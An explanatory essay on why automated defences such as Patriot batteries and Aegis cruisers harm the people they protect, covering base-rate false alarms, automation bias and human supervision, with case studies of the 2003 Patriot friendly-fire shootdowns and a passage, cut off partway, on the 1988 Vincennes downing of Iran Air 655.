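# How automated defensive systems come to harm the people they protect

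## What an automated defence decides, and where it can go wrong

An automated defensive system detects a threat and acts on it, or recommends an action, with little or no human work in between. Warships carry guns that find, track and shoot down incoming missiles. Some airliners have software that pushes the nose down when the wings seem about to lose lift, and many office computers run a program that locks away suspicious files. The military versions have existed for decades. Three American systems, the Phalanx gun on ships, the Navy's Aegis combat system and the Army's Patriot missile battery, can select and engage a target without a human under defined conditions, according to *Hands on the Trigger* (Americans for Responsible Innovation, 2026). *Meaning-less Human Control* (Bode and Watts, 2021), a study of 28 air defence systems, reports that at least 89 militaries use air defence systems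 of some kind.

People automate defence because threats arrive too fast for them to handle or because there is too much data to check. Supersonic aircraft and better missiles cut the time that air defence crews had to react. In computer security, Axelsson's *The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection* describes a hypothetical office with a couple of dozen users whose machines write about a million log records a day, including records of perhaps one or two attempted break-ins. But a machine that can launch a missile or take over a computer within seconds can do damage just as quickly when it is wrong, and the people within its reach are often the ones it is meant to protect.

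### Detect, classify, decide, act

Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens (2000), in *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation*, divided the work a machine can take over from a person into four functions: acquiring information, analysing it, choosing an action, and carrying it out. In a defensive system, these are detecting, classifying, deciding and acting. Designers can automate each function to a different degree, so a missile battery may classify aircraft automatically but leave firing to its crew.

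Such a battery first detects objects by radar, and a computer turns the radar echoes into tracks. A track is the computer's record of one object's position, speed and direction. The radar can miss an object, or the computer can create a track for something that does not exist. *AI Safety and Automation Bias* (Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita, 2024) describes an Aegis setting that removes tracks resembling weather clutter from the crew's displays.

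The computer or the crew then identifies the track as, for example, friend, unknown or hostile, based on its position and speed, its electronic emissions, and its answer to IFF (identification friend or foe), a radio query that a friendly aircraft's transponder answers with a coded reply. A correct reply is good evidence that the aircraft is friendly, but silence is much weaker evidence that it is an enemy, because the transponder may be broken or switched off, or the equipment that sends the query may be faulty. A 1991 US Navy training manual, quoted by Kahn and colleagues, warned sailors of this and told them to get as many aircraft as possible onto the contact. If time was short, they had to assume it was an enemy, so a missing reply had the most influence when nobody had time to check it.

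Security software faces the same problem with different evidence. Axelsson distinguishes signature detection, which looks for patterns of known attacks and has trouble with new ones, from anomaly detection, which flags whatever is unusual for a given user. An anomaly detector can catch a new attack, but it can also flag an accountant who works at midnight once a year, and an attacker can gradually train it to treat hostile behaviour as normal.

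The system decides what to do by applying rules to the classified object. These rules determine whether the object is inside the defended zone, which of several targets comes first, and whether a person must approve the action. They are written for a particular kind of attack, so they can be wrong for the situation even when the classification is right. In the last step, the system launches an interceptor, removes a file or pushes an aircraft's nose down. The action may miss, or it may hit the right target and also hurt someone else, and it often cannot be undone.

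Faults at different steps combine. Kelsey Atherton, in Brookings' *Understanding the errors introduced by military AI applications*, stresses that it is hard to predict how failures in communication, identification and fire control will interact. A transponder failure need not lead to deaths if the air-defence crew can reach a headquarters that knows whose aircraft it is.

### Why rare threats make for false alarms

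A false positive occurs when a system treats a harmless object, file, person or sample as a threat, for example if an antivirus program quarantines a payroll spreadsheet. A false negative is a real threat that the system misses, such as a new virus that matches no known signature. Misidentification is a narrower term than false positive. It means that the system detected a real object but gave it the wrong identity, as when an air-defence battery labels a friendly jet a missile. A track that corresponds to no real object is a false positive but not a misidentification.

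The share of a system's alarms that are false depends heavily on the base rate, which is how common real threats are among everything the system examines. If two of the 100,000 events in an office's daily logs are break-ins, the base rate is one in 50,000. People tend to overlook it. Axelsson gives the standard example of a medical test that is right 99% of the time, for both the sick and the healthy, and a disease that one person in 10,000 has. A patient who tests positive has only about a 1% chance of being ill, because the 1% of healthy people who test positive far outnumber the sick.

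The same reasoning gives a formula for any defence. Let F be the number of harmless objects it examines, p the chance that it misclassifies one of them, T the number of real threats and d the chance that it detects one. Then it raises F·p false alarms and T·d true ones, on average, and

false share of alarms = F·p / (F·p + T·d)

The 2003 Iraq war provides real values for F and T. The Defense Science Board (2005), a committee that advises the US Secretary of Defense, counted 41,000 coalition flights and nine enemy ballistic missiles that threatened areas Patriot was defending. Patriot batteries engaged all nine missiles, so d can be set to 1. The values of p below are illustrative, not estimates of Patriot's actual error rate.

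| Chance p of misclassifying a flight | False alarms expected | True alarms | False share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100,000 | 0.41 | 9 | 4% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 4.1 | 9 | 31% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 41 | 9 | 82% |
| 1 in 100 | 410 | 9 | 98% |

Four out of five alarms from a classifier that gets 999 flights in 1,000 right would thus be false. To keep false alarms below half of all alarms, it would have to misclassify fewer than one flight in about 4,600. If the same classifier, still making one error in 1,000, faced an attack of 900 missiles, only about 4% of its alarms would be false, because missiles would make up a much larger share of what it classified.

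Catching more intrusions barely raises the share of alarms that are real. In Axelsson's office, with one false alarm per 100,000 harmless events, about 66% of alarms are real if the system catches every intrusion and 58% if it catches only seven in ten. With one false alarm per 1,000 harmless events, only about 2% are real, even if the system catches every intrusion. Most alarms can be false even when attacks are more common. A lecture from UT Austin's *Intrusion Detection* gives the example of a network where 1% of traffic is hostile and the detector is 90% accurate, and about 92% of its alarms are false.

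In the Patriot example, the p in the table is the chance of an error per flight, but a battery has many opportunities to go wrong during each flight. The Defense Science Board estimated that, with 60 fire units on the ground, there were possibly millions of observations of friendly aircraft. Suppose each flight meant a hundred separate looks. An error rate of one flight in 10,000 would then be about one error per million looks. A trial of 10,000 looks would show no errors 99 times in 100, so ordinary testing could easily pass such a system as flawless.

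False alarms also change the people who receive them, but the effect differs between security officers and missile crews. A security officer who gets a hundred false alarms a day and two real ones soon stops checking them. Axelsson, drawing on studies of industrial plants, thought most operators would lose faith well before that, when half their alarms were false. If one flight in 10,000 is misclassified, the table implies about 13 false alarms in a month of war, shared among 60 fire units, so most missile crews would see none or one. They could not learn from experience how often the system was wrong and would have to rely on what they had been taught in training.

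### Catching more, hitting more

Any classifier needs a threshold, the amount of evidence at which it classifies an object as hostile. With a lower threshold, a defensive system catches more attacks but also hits more of the people it protects. Suppose a battery at a low threshold stops all nine missiles but raises 41 false alarms, and at a higher one stops eight and raises four. Which setting is better depends on how much harm a missed missile and a false alarm would each do.

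Weighing the deaths that each kind of error would cause can favour shooting uncomfortably often. If a missile that gets through would kill a hundred people and a wrongful shot would kill a crew of two, firing leads to fewer deaths on average whenever the chance that the target is a missile exceeds 2/(2 + 100), or about 2%. In the table's third row, 18% of alarms are real, which is far above that threshold, so a commander could know that most alarms are false and still have a reason to fire on all of them.

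This calculation leaves out a third option, which is to wait and gather more information. *Intrusion-Detection Policies for IT Security Breaches* describes the same dilemma, in which acting on every signal is expensive when attackers are rare but ignoring the signals makes the system useless, and proposes waiting-time policies to address it. In the Brookings article, the analyst Larry Lewis similarly argues that the military could let an unmanned platform move closer and look again, at the risk of losing it. This works when only a machine is at risk, but it doesn't help a battery guarding a city.

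A defence can wait only as long as its decision time, the time between a system's warning and the last moment when a person can still change the outcome. If a radar picks up a missile 30 seconds before impact, the computer needs eight seconds to classify it, and the interceptor must leave at least ten seconds before impact, the crew has 12 seconds to decide. A faster missile or a slower classifier shortens that time. A commentary in War on the Rocks argues that in very fast defences, such as those of ships against missiles, requiring a human to approve each shot can make the result worse.

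### What the human is there to do

A system with a human in the loop acts only after a person approves. For example, a battery recommends a shot and waits for an officer to press the button. With a human on the loop, also called supervisory control, the system acts unless a person stops it, so the battery might fire in ten seconds if nobody presses "hold". *The Human Side of Automation* (Hawley, Mares and Giammanco, 2005), a US Army Research Laboratory report, reproduces the engineer Thomas Sheridan's ten-level scale of automation, which places these arrangements at level five, where the computer carries out its suggestion if the operator approves, and level six, where the operator has a limited time to veto it.

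The labels describe a mode of operation more than a machine. Patriot and Aegis can each run in either mode, and the Lieber Institute's *Why Binding Limitations on Autonomous Weapons Will Remain Elusive* criticises the Pentagon's official definitions because many existing weapons therefore fit several of them at once. US policy does not require a human in the loop. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026), the Pentagon's directive on autonomous weapons requires "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", which covers decisions about how, when, where and why to use a weapon but need not include manual control of it. The directive exempts cyberspace capabilities.

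A person who approves or vetoes a machine's decisions adds safety only by catching its mistakes. Automation bias, which Hawley and colleagues define as "unwarranted over-reliance on automation", makes those mistakes harder to catch. Kahn and colleagues describe two forms: people fail to act because the machine gave no alert, or they follow the machine when it is wrong. In their civilian example, British Post Office managers found it easier to believe that hundreds of sub-postmasters were stealing than that the accounting system was faulty, and 736 were wrongly prosecuted on the system's evidence.

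People are poorly suited to monitoring. Hawley and colleagues cite research in which even highly motivated operators struggled to watch a quiet display for more than about half an hour. Bode and Watts add that people who describe human control usually assume that operators know enough about what is happening around them, and understand how the computer picks its targets well enough to question its choices. An officer with 12 seconds and only the computer's label to go on is in no position to question them.

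### Four routes to harm

The most familiar error is misidentification, where the system detects a real object but mislabels it. An air defence system may classify an allied jet as a missile, or an air sampler may report a harmless soil bacterium as a weapon. Better classifiers help, as does a crew with a second source of information.

A false track or a faulty input introduces an error before the system classifies anything. The system then responds correctly to a situation that does not exist, as when a broken sensor indicates a stall and the software pushes down the nose of an aircraft that was flying normally. Improving the classifier helps little if its input is false, and a person checking the decision may be relying on the same bad data.

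An automated defence can hurt people even when every step works. For example, an interceptor might destroy a real drone over a city, and the wreckage might fall on a street. This could happen with a system that never mistakes a harmless object for a threat. Reducing this harm depends on where and when the defence acts, and on whether people below have taken cover.

The last way these systems cause harm involves no threat, real or imagined. Security software runs deep inside the computers it guards and can stop almost anything on them, so a defect in the software can stop the computer itself. In July 2024, a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed Windows machines around the world. There was no alarm for anyone to approve or veto, and the human decision that mattered was whether to send the update to every customer at once.

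Most of those harmed in these ways were under the system's protection, including allied aircrews, airline passengers and hospitals whose computers froze. A few were bystanders, such as the passengers of the Iranian airliner that an American cruiser shot down in 1988. The ship was not protecting them, but they died because their aircraft was misidentified, as did the aircrews shot down by their own side.

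## Patriot missiles and allied aircraft in Iraq, 2003

During the invasion of Iraq in March and April 2003, US Army Patriot batteries shot down two allied aircraft, a British Tornado and a US Navy F/A-18 Hornet, killing all three people aboard. The batteries also stopped the Iraqi ballistic missiles they fired at. The Army first fielded Patriot in 1984, mainly to shoot down aircraft. After the 1991 Gulf War, the Pentagon spent about $3 billion to make it better at hitting ballistic missiles, according to Government Executive's *Army describes Patriot missile friendly fire problems* (2003). A battery has a radar, launchers and a control van where two soldiers sit side by side at screens. Several batteries report to a battalion headquarters, which compares their radar tracks and can order them to fire.

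### An automatic mode from a nuclear defence

In Patriot's semi-automatic mode, the crew must authorize each launch, while in automatic mode the system launches missiles itself unless the crew intervenes. The crew can abort a missile in flight in either mode.

*Patriot Wars* (Hawley, 2017) traces Patriot's automatic mode to Safeguard, a system the United States deployed briefly in the 1970s against nuclear missiles. John Hawley, an Army Research Laboratory psychologist who began working on Patriot in the late 1970s, heard from one of the manufacturer's engineers that the company had adapted Safeguard's firing logic. Once someone gave Safeguard permission to start, the computer controlled the battle. Hawley thinks that was reasonable for a weapon meant to meet the first salvo of a nuclear war at the edge of space, where commanders would have tolerated almost any risk of error.

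Patriot works much lower, in airspace it shares with friendly jets, where the same logic was "brittle". It sorted clear cases well but ambiguous ones badly. In automatic mode, an operator also had few chances to question or adjust the computer's actions, short of stopping the shot.

The Army knew some of this from the start, and its first guidance told crews not to use automatic mode. When Iraq fired Scud ballistic missiles in 1991, crews switched to automatic because people cannot work through an intercept by hand in the time available. Anecdotal reports described close calls with friendly aircraft, but there were no shootdowns, and according to Hawley the Army went home very pleased with the system. It then reduced its crews' experience and training. Its confidence rested on shaky evidence, since Congress's auditors later found that Patriot had intercepted no more than four of 47 Scuds,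 according to NBC News' *Navy jet misidentified before shootdown*.

Hawley (2007), in *Looking Back at 20 Years of MANPRINT on Patriot*, reports that a series of later tests showed the automatic logic misclassifying aircraft and missiles. Software upgrades did not fully fix the problem. The people who trained the operators did not learn of it and went on teaching crews to react quickly, engage early and trust the system.

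### The Tornado

On the night of 22 March, Flight Lieutenants Kevin Main and David Williams were flying a Royal Air Force Tornado back to Ali Al Salem air base in Kuwait. The Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR MK4A ZG710* (2004), which summarises the RAF's board of inquiry, is the fullest public account of what followed. As the Tornado began its descent, a symbol on a Patriot crew's screen showed an anti-radiation missile, which homes in on radar transmissions, coming straight at them. The battery sent an identification friend or foe (IFF) query and got no answer. The crew fired, and their missile hit the Tornado at just under 18,000 feet, killing both men instantly.

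Patriot's computer had compared the aircraft's flight path with criteria for anti-radiation missiles. The criteria were very broad because programmers had based them on the many such missiles in service around the world, and a jet descending towards an airfield could meet them. The board thought the criteria should have been based on the weapons Iraq was known to have. Iraq fired no anti-radiation weapons at coalition ground systems during the war, according to The Times' *Tornado crew shot down after friend or foe system failed* (2004), so any alarm of this type was bound to be false, however accurate the classifier.

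A correct IFF reply would have prevented the shot. Ground crew had tested the Tornado's encrypted IFF (Mode 4) before engine start and found it working, and there is evidence that the navigator checked the switches at the right times. But the board found no firm evidence that the aircraft had answered any query during the mission. The board thought the most likely explanation was a power failure that the cockpit did not display. The RAF had a procedure for returning with a failed transponder, but the crew had no reason to use it because they thought theirs was working.

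The coalition also used an unencrypted code, Mode 1, but the battery had not loaded the codes for it. The board thought this was partly because the battery's communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, so it could reach battalion headquarters only by radio through a neighbouring battery, with no data link. Loading the codes might not have saved the Tornado, since the power failure could have prevented the aircraft from sending a Mode 1 reply as well. A wider view of the airspace would probably have helped more. The board considered that it would have made the crew more likely to recognise a friendly aircraft with a faulty transponder.

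*A System Theoretic Safety Analysis of Friendly Fire Prevention* (McCarthy, 2013), an MIT thesis on the accident, points out that the battery was left with one source of identification. When Mode 4 failed, nothing else could show that the computer was wrong. The radio relay was too slow for the crew to ask headquarters about a missile that seemed to be approaching, but headquarters could have used it beforehand to tell the crew to narrow the criteria by hand.

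Early accounts put much of the blame on the dead airmen. Government Executive wrote in July 2003 that the Tornado had reportedly failed to return through a zone cleared for friendly aircraft, and some press reports said the crew had forgotten to switch on their IFF. The board, which had the flight recorder and the wreckage, found that the Tornado had followed the published speed and height procedures and that the navigator had not switched the IFF off. It added that the procedures did not take the positions of the Patriot batteries into account.

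The American inquiry cleared the missile crew too. They had fired in "perceived self-defense" and within the rules, according to the American Forces Press Service's *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (2004), and US Central Command, which ran the war, attributed the misidentification to the failed transponder. This explanation is much narrower than the British one, which lists eight contributory factors, including the rules of engagement themselves. The failed transponder explains why nothing overruled the computer, but not why the computer mistook a landing jet for a missile.

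Official sources disagree about how long the Patriot crew had to decide. The RAF board put it at about one minute, while Hawley's 2007 report says less than ten seconds. Neither explains how the time was measured, and they may have timed different things. The minute could run from the first warning to the expected impact, and the ten seconds could be what was left for a human decision after the computer had classified the track and the IFF query had gone unanswered. The Times reports that the Tornado was about 16 miles from the battery, "one minute's flying time", when the missile hit it, so the board may have calculated the minute from that distance. The conversion would be rough, because 16 miles a minute is 960 miles an hour, much faster than a jet normally comes in to land. Hawley's figure appears in a sentence about ballistic missiles, which is not what this crew thought they were facing.

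The board's figure probably deserves more weight, because the board had witness statements from both sides as well as the recorder. If it is right, the crew had time to hold fire briefly. The board judged that this might have been enough, because the computer would probably have reclassified the Tornado as its flight path changed. If the crew had under ten seconds, waiting would have been much riskier for people who believed a missile was heading for their radar.

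Two days later an American F-16 pilot nearly became the next casualty. Government Executive reports that a Patriot crew had left their battery on automatic while they took cover, and the battery identified the F-16 as hostile. The pilot believed the radar had targeted the aircraft and fired a missile at the radar, damaging it but hurting nobody.

### The Hornet

After the loss of the Tornado, commanders had batteries put their launchers on standby. The computer could stay in automatic mode and run the whole engagement process, but no missile could launch until someone returned a launcher to ready. Hawley infers that commanders wanted a second look before each shot.

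*Blue On Blue* (Riggs, 2004), an investigation by a Texas television reporter embedded with a Patriot battalion, describes screens in Kuwait that showed missiles where there were none and labelled friendly jets as missiles. Once, before the invasion, an employee of Raytheon, the manufacturer, burst into the operations centre shouting at the soldiers not to shoot. The soldiers told Riggs that they had nearly shot down a Navy F-18. Raytheon's trainer could not get the system to reproduce the false tracks, so crews had no way to practise telling them from real ones.

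A battery in Jordan had seen similar tracks before the war, but nobody warned the units in Kuwait that were supporting the Marines. An internal information paper, the U.S. Army's *Operation Iraqi Freedom* (2003), confirms that Patriot sites across the region did not tell each other about anomalies. Among the problems it lists is that soldiers knew very little about the settings loaded into Patriot at start-up or how they affect the way it fights.

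Just after midnight on 2 April, Lieutenant Nathan White was flying an F/A-18 back to the carrier Kitty Hawk from a mission over central Iraq. According to Central Command's findings, as reported in The Washington Post's *Investigation Finds U.S. Missiles Downed Navy Jet* (2004), one Patriot battery reported an incoming missile to the command centre, which also marked the track as a missile. Seconds later, a second battery, closer to the front, detected the track and concluded that it was the target. Each report made both batteries and the command centre more confident that the track was a missile. Riggs's sources add that the display showed a launch point in Iraq and an impact point at the second battery's position.

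The tactical director, the officer running the air battle at battalion headquarters, then gave the order "Bring your launchers to ready". According to Hawley, this officer only meant to prepare. But the batteries were in automatic mode for ballistic missiles, and only the standby setting kept them from firing. As soon as a launcher came to ready, the system fired. The tactical director either did not know that the batteries were on automatic or forgot under pressure. White reported seeing two launches and tried to evade the missiles, but had less than ten seconds.

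It remains unclear what the radars had detected. According to Central Command's summary, operators mistook White's aircraft for a missile. According to Hawley's 2017 account, electromagnetic interference produced a false track of a ballistic missile, and the PAC-3 interceptor found White's jet while searching for that missile. The PAC-3 destroys its target by colliding with it and uses its own seeker at the end of its flight. Hawley had earlier written that the system "misclassified" the F/A-18. The question may be impossible to settle because, according to Riggs, none of the battalion's data recorders was working.

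The two accounts call for different fixes. If interference created the track, neither better rules for telling a jet from a missile nor a better IFF system would have done much to protect White, because a false track has no transponder to answer the query. If the interference affected both radars, the second battery's report was much weaker confirmation than people at headquarters thought.

The crew could have pressed a tab on the display to see whether the track was moving at the speed of a missile or an aircraft, but the interceptors had launched before anyone looked. About a hundred miles to the south, another battery watched the second F/A-18 in White's flight change from "unknown" to "ballistic missile" on its screen and received orders to launch. Its officers had more time, examined the flight data and held fire. The next day, the battery that had shot White down saw 15 apparent ballistic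 missiles on its screen at once, which were probably friendly aircraft. It had lost contact with headquarters and had the authority to shoot, but its officers no longer trusted the system and did not fire.

These last episodes come from Riggs's unnamed Army sources, so they carry less weight than an official finding. If they are accurate, they are the best evidence from the war that a Patriot crew could catch this kind of mistake. All the crews had much the same equipment, but the ones who held fire had either more time or a recent reason to be suspicious.

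The investigators disagreed about whom to blame. An Army board recommended a reprimand for the tactical director because it found that there was enough information to abort the missiles after launch. Hawley thought this was plain hindsight. Central Command found that soldiers had broken procedures, without saying which, when they brought the launchers to ready, but decided against disciplinary action.

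### Nine missiles and two aircraft

American Patriot units made 11 engagements in the war, nine against ballistic missiles and two against allied aircraft. That is a friendly-fire rate of 18%, which the general in charge of Army air defence considered unacceptable. Coalition aircraft made 41,000 flights, so the two losses come to about one in every 20,000 flights. The first rate is so much higher because Iraq fired so few missiles. The second understates the risk, because many of those flights presumably never came within range of a battery.

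The missile defence itself worked. The U.S. Army's *Army Announces Patriot Missile System's Performance In Operation Iraqi Freedom* (2004) reports nine intercepts out of nine and says that Patriot "undoubtedly saved many lives". The Defense Science Board counted eight definite successes and one probable, and judged the result "a substantial success". None of the nine incoming missiles hurt anyone in the coalition or damaged anything. The missiles were fairly slow and, unlike the Scuds of 1991, did not break up in flight, but they had a short range, and crews were trying to hit them high up in case they carried chemical warheads.

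No one knows how many lives this saved. Riggs reports that Army commanders credited the first intercept, on 20 March, with protecting 4,000 soldiers and 100 helicopters at a single site in Kuwait. Arms Control Today's *Patriot Scorecard Mixed; PAC-3 Use Limited* reports that, according to a Central Command spokeswoman, Patriot did not fire at six more Iraqi missiles because of where they were expected to land.

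One of the three shortfalls the Board identified behind the friendly fire was Mode 4 IFF, which had "performed very poorly", as it had in many exercises. The Board was puzzled that nobody had mustered the will to fix it. According to an Army briefing obtained by Government Executive, one cause was that aircraft received so many electronic queries that their transponders jammed. Philip Coyle, a former head of Pentagon weapons testing, told the magazine that tests had shown identification problems as far back as the early 1990s.

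The next shortfall was that the major air defence systems, including Patriot batteries, Aegis ships and AWACS radar planes, lacked the links to exchange tracks and work out which ones referred to the same object, so a battery could be "very much alone". This describes the Tornado shootdown well but the Hornet shootdown poorly, because the battery that fired on the Hornet was in touch with its headquarters, and the error spread through the shared picture. Connecting more units helps only if at least one of them has different and better information.

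Finally, the Board thought Patriot's way of operating was wrong for this war. Its displays, software and procedures were designed for a heavy missile attack, with a largely automatic system and operators who trusted it. In Iraq, friendly flights outnumbered enemy missiles by more than 4,000 to one. Patriot had orders to stop ballistic missiles, not aircraft, and permission to protect itself against anti-radiation missiles. It was acting on that permission when it killed Main and Williams.

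### What the Army changed, and whether it worked

The standby rule failed within two weeks because it put the human decision in the wrong place; the soldiers' attention had little to do with it. With the computer on automatic, making a launcher ready was a decision to fire at whatever the computer was tracking, even though it sounded like a preliminary step. The Army later replaced standby with Weapon Safe, which Hawley describes in *Not by widgets alone* (Armed Forces Journal, 2011). Under Weapon Safe, an operator has to consent explicitly before the system engages a track. That removes the ambiguity that led to White's death, though a crew that believes a false track can still consent to shooting at it.

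After the second shootdown, the Air Force took away Patriot units' authority to fire, even in self-defence. Patriot units launched no more missiles in the war, but there were also no more ballistic missiles to shoot at, so nobody learned how much the rule would have weakened the defence against them. Hawley writes that the rule effectively took Patriot "out of the fight", because a ballistic missile often arrives before a distant headquarters can approve a shot. It's also hard to say how many friendly aircraft the rule saved. By Riggs's account, the battery still had authority to fire when the 15 false missiles appeared the day after White's death, and it held fire because its officers distrusted them. Similar restrictions were still in place in 2017.

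Commanders also told pilots to use unencrypted IFF, which was more reliable, according to *Fact*, an article in The National Interest. The RAF decided to have every aircraft exchange an IFF query and reply with a controller after take-off, and to modify the Tornado so that the cockpit warning would come on for every kind of IFF failure. These modest changes address what went wrong on 22 March, because a crew that knew its transponder had failed could have followed the existing procedure.

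The larger technical changes came more slowly. The Army gave battalions satellite radios to link them with higher headquarters and developed new software, Post-Deployment Build 6, to correct many of the faults the war had exposed. It also tried out a battalion-level fire coordination centre, modelled on the combat information centre of an Aegis cruiser. The centre would take over the decision to shoot, because the Army thought two people in a van could no longer do the job. It was meant to give decision-makers more information without slowing them down too much.

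In 2006 the Army ran an operational test of the software and the new centre together. Hawley, whose laboratory took part as an evaluator, reports that simulated friendly-fire shootdowns and the conditions that lead to them were "still all-too-frequent". The system dropped tracks or matched them wrongly, and units lost their network connections. Hawley's team had warned during the preparations that the test unit's crews were not reaching their performance goals. The test therefore gives some idea of how the new equipment would do in the field, where crews had much the same training, but does not show how well it would do with expert operators. By Hawley's account, the request to release the software to units nonetheless played down the human problems.

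The Defense Science Board and the Army Research Laboratory pressed harder for training than for any other remedy. *Training for Effective Human Supervisory Control of Air and Missile Defense Systems* (Hawley, Mares and Giammanco, 2006) reproduces an extract from the Board's classified report in which the Board calls for confusing scenarios with "unbriefed surprises". The Army added situations like those of 2003 to its courses, and instructors began teaching students to question the computer's classifications. Hawley thinks the Army's most important change may have been accepting that the system could be wrong.

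But the courses did not get much longer. Hawley's laboratory and the Air Defense School worked with soldiers from an operational Patriot unit to demonstrate how to run repeated practice on difficult cases under expert instructors. The demonstration succeeded by its own criteria. Units could then buy the extra training equipment, but the Army largely did not adopt the teaching method. In 2017 Hawley wrote that errors like those of 2003 still occurred in tests of new Patriot software, especially when events departed from the script and operators faced situations they had not trained for.

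### The trouble with an undertrained crew

Major General Michael Vane, who commanded the Army's air defence centre, asked the laboratory how to keep soldiers alert through "23 hours and 59 minutes of boredom followed by one minute of panic". Hawley answered that the problem had begun years earlier. As the computer took over more of the work, the operator's job had become supervision, which takes more knowledge of the system than running it by hand. But the Army trained and tested operators on drills, and moved them to other jobs before they could become proficient.

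Hawley concludes from this that an automated weapon with a badly trained crew is in practice fully automatic. The official requirement for "positive human control" did little to prevent this, because in Hawley's experience officials treated it as met whenever there was "a warm body" at the controls. The 2006 training report sets a stricter standard, counting a decision to fire as human control only if the crew has thought the problem through and has not simply gone along with the computer.

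The RAF board found that the Patriot crew that shot down the Tornado were fully trained by the Army's standards and had followed their training. This is a fair objection to putting so much weight on training, since more of the same would only have made them faster. Hawley accepts this, so the proposed reforms concern the kind of training more than the amount. But Hawley also writes that it may often be unreasonable to expect people to supervise a complex automated system reliably. If so, even excellent training would leave some of these errors in place, and the designers would have to build in more time or better ways to check.

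Hawley still accepts automatic fire in some situations. In a mass attack by ballistic missiles, operators who insisted on approving every shot could be overwhelmed, and the people they were guarding would be harmed, so distrusting the computer too much is also an error. On this view, a commander should use automatic mode against a mass missile attack but keep people in charge when many friendly aircraft are flying, as they were over Iraq.

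The Defense Science Board expected future wars to involve missiles and aircraft at the same time. Letting the system engage only ballistic missiles automatically, and leaving everything else to the crew, seems sensible in a war with few missiles and many friendly jets, provided the computer classifies each track correctly. On 2 April, the batteries were in automatic mode for ballistic missiles, and the computer wrongly classified a friendly jet as one.

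## Two Aegis cruisers: an airliner in 1988, the Navy's own jets in 2024

The US Navy's Aegis cruisers have fired by mistake much as the Patriot batteries did in Iraq, although far more people on a cruiser are involved in the decision to fire. On 3 July 1988, USS Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner over the Persian Gulf and killed all 290 people aboard. On 22 December 2024, USS Gettysburg fired at two American fighters over the Red Sea and destroyed one. In each case the captain, not the automated system, decided to fire. He had a roomful of sailors at consoles to advise him, but he was wrong about what he was shooting at.

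### What Aegis does and what it leaves to the crew

Aegis joins a ship's radar, computers, displays and missiles into one system. Its SPY-1 radar follows many aircraft at once at long range. The computers give each track a number, attach any IFF (identification friend or foe) replies to it, and exchange tracks with other ships over a radio data link. The crew operates Aegis from the combat information center, a dark room full of consoles.

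The main source on how this worked in 1988 is the U.S. Department of Defense's *Investigation into the Circumstances Surrounding the Downing of Iran Air Flight 655* (1988), which contains Rear Admiral William Fogarty's inquiry and comments from the senior officers who reviewed it. Aboard Vincennes, four large screens showed the captain and his senior officers a map with a symbol for each track. The screens could not show altitude, so someone had to select the track and read its altitude from a small text display at a console.

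Aegis did not identify the type of aircraft either. The radar operators could not judge a contact's size, so an Airbus looked the same as a fighter. Admiral William Crowe, chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, wrote that identification was "still a matter for human judgment". The crew had to work it out from clues such as altitude and IFF replies. A Mode II reply pointed to a military aircraft, because airliners did not carry that mode, but a Mode III reply proved little, because any aircraft could send one.

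### Seven minutes over the Persian Gulf

Iran and Iraq were at war in 1988, and both were attacking merchant ships in the Gulf. The Navy was escorting tankers there. A year earlier, an Iraqi aircraft had attacked an American frigate, USS Stark, by mistake. Iran had recently moved F-14 fighters to Bandar Abbas, an airport that airliners and the air force shared. Intelligence reports warned of an attack around the 4th of July.

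On the morning of 3 July, Vincennes and the frigate Elmer Montgomery were in a gunfight with Iranian speedboats. Four minutes after the two ships opened fire, Iran Air Flight 655 took off from Bandar Abbas for Dubai, 27 minutes late. The distances and altitudes below come from Vincennes's data tapes.

| Time (GMT) | Distance (nautical miles) | Recorded altitude (feet) | Aboard Vincennes |
|---|---|---|---|
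| 06:47 | 47 | Taking off | The radar detects the aircraft, and an operator labels it "unknown, assumed enemy" |
| 06:50 | 34 | 6,160 | A sailor reports a military IFF code and a possible F-14 |
| 06:51 | 29 | 7,000 | The ship tells its task force commander that it will fire at 20 miles unless the aircraft turns away |
| 06:52 | 20 | 10,000 | The captain, William Rogers, holds fire |
| 06:53 | 16 | 11,230 | Rogers hears that the aircraft is descending and decides to fire |
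| 06:54 | 10 | 12,950 | Two missiles launch and hit the airliner about eight miles from the ship |

The report of an F-14 began with a real signal that did not come from the airliner. The sailor in charge of identification had selected the airliner as it took off. His IFF box received signals from one area at a time, and that area did not move with the aircraft. He left it over Bandar Abbas for almost 90 seconds while the airliner flew on. The weather that day carried radio signals unusually far, so the box probably picked up a military aircraft parked at the airport. It showed Mode II code 1100, which the Navy associated with Iranian F-14s. The main Aegis computer never attached that code to the airliner's track. It held only the airliner's correct civilian code, 6760, from takeoff to impact.

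Several people tried to check whether the aircraft was an airliner. Cox (2018), the director of the Navy's history office, writes in *The Fog of War* that a sailor looked for the flight in the airline schedule and missed it, partly because the room was dark, the airport was in a different time zone and the flight was late. An officer jumped up and told Rogers that the aircraft was possibly commercial. Rogers raised a hand to show that he had heard. By then one of the ship's two main guns had jammed, and the ship was turning so hard to bring the other to bear that books and loose gear were falling off the consoles.

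The crew also radioed the aircraft and got no answer. By Cox's count they sent seven warnings on the military distress frequency and three on the international one, but none on air traffic control frequencies. Fogarty found that the wording did not make clear which aircraft the ship was calling. He also thought the pilot was probably too busy with the climb and the controllers to monitor the distress channel. Vincennes then pointed its fire-control radar at the aircraft. This would have alarmed a fighter pilot, but airliners normally have no equipment to detect it. An airliner was therefore about as likely as an attacker not to respond to the radio calls or the radar.

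Experience misled the crew too. In the month before the shootdown, American ships in the Gulf challenged 150 aircraft by radio, and only two were commercial. That made an airliner seem unlikely. Yet at least 1,775 commercial flights passed through Oman's control centre in one week that July. Ships seldom had to challenge them because most flew high and were easy to recognise. An airliner still climbing out of an Iranian airport was one of the few that were hard to recognise.

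### A climb reported as a descent

The ship's radar and the aircraft's transponder showed the airliner climbing the whole time, and the frigate USS Sides also tracked it climbing. But in the last half minute before Rogers decided to fire, a petty officer on the internal voice circuit announced that the aircraft was losing height and gaining speed. By the end he was reportedly yelling. Rogers's adviser on air warfare passed the report on without looking at the display in front of him, which showed the altitude rising. The adviser later told investigators that he had reacted to people he knew to be reliable.

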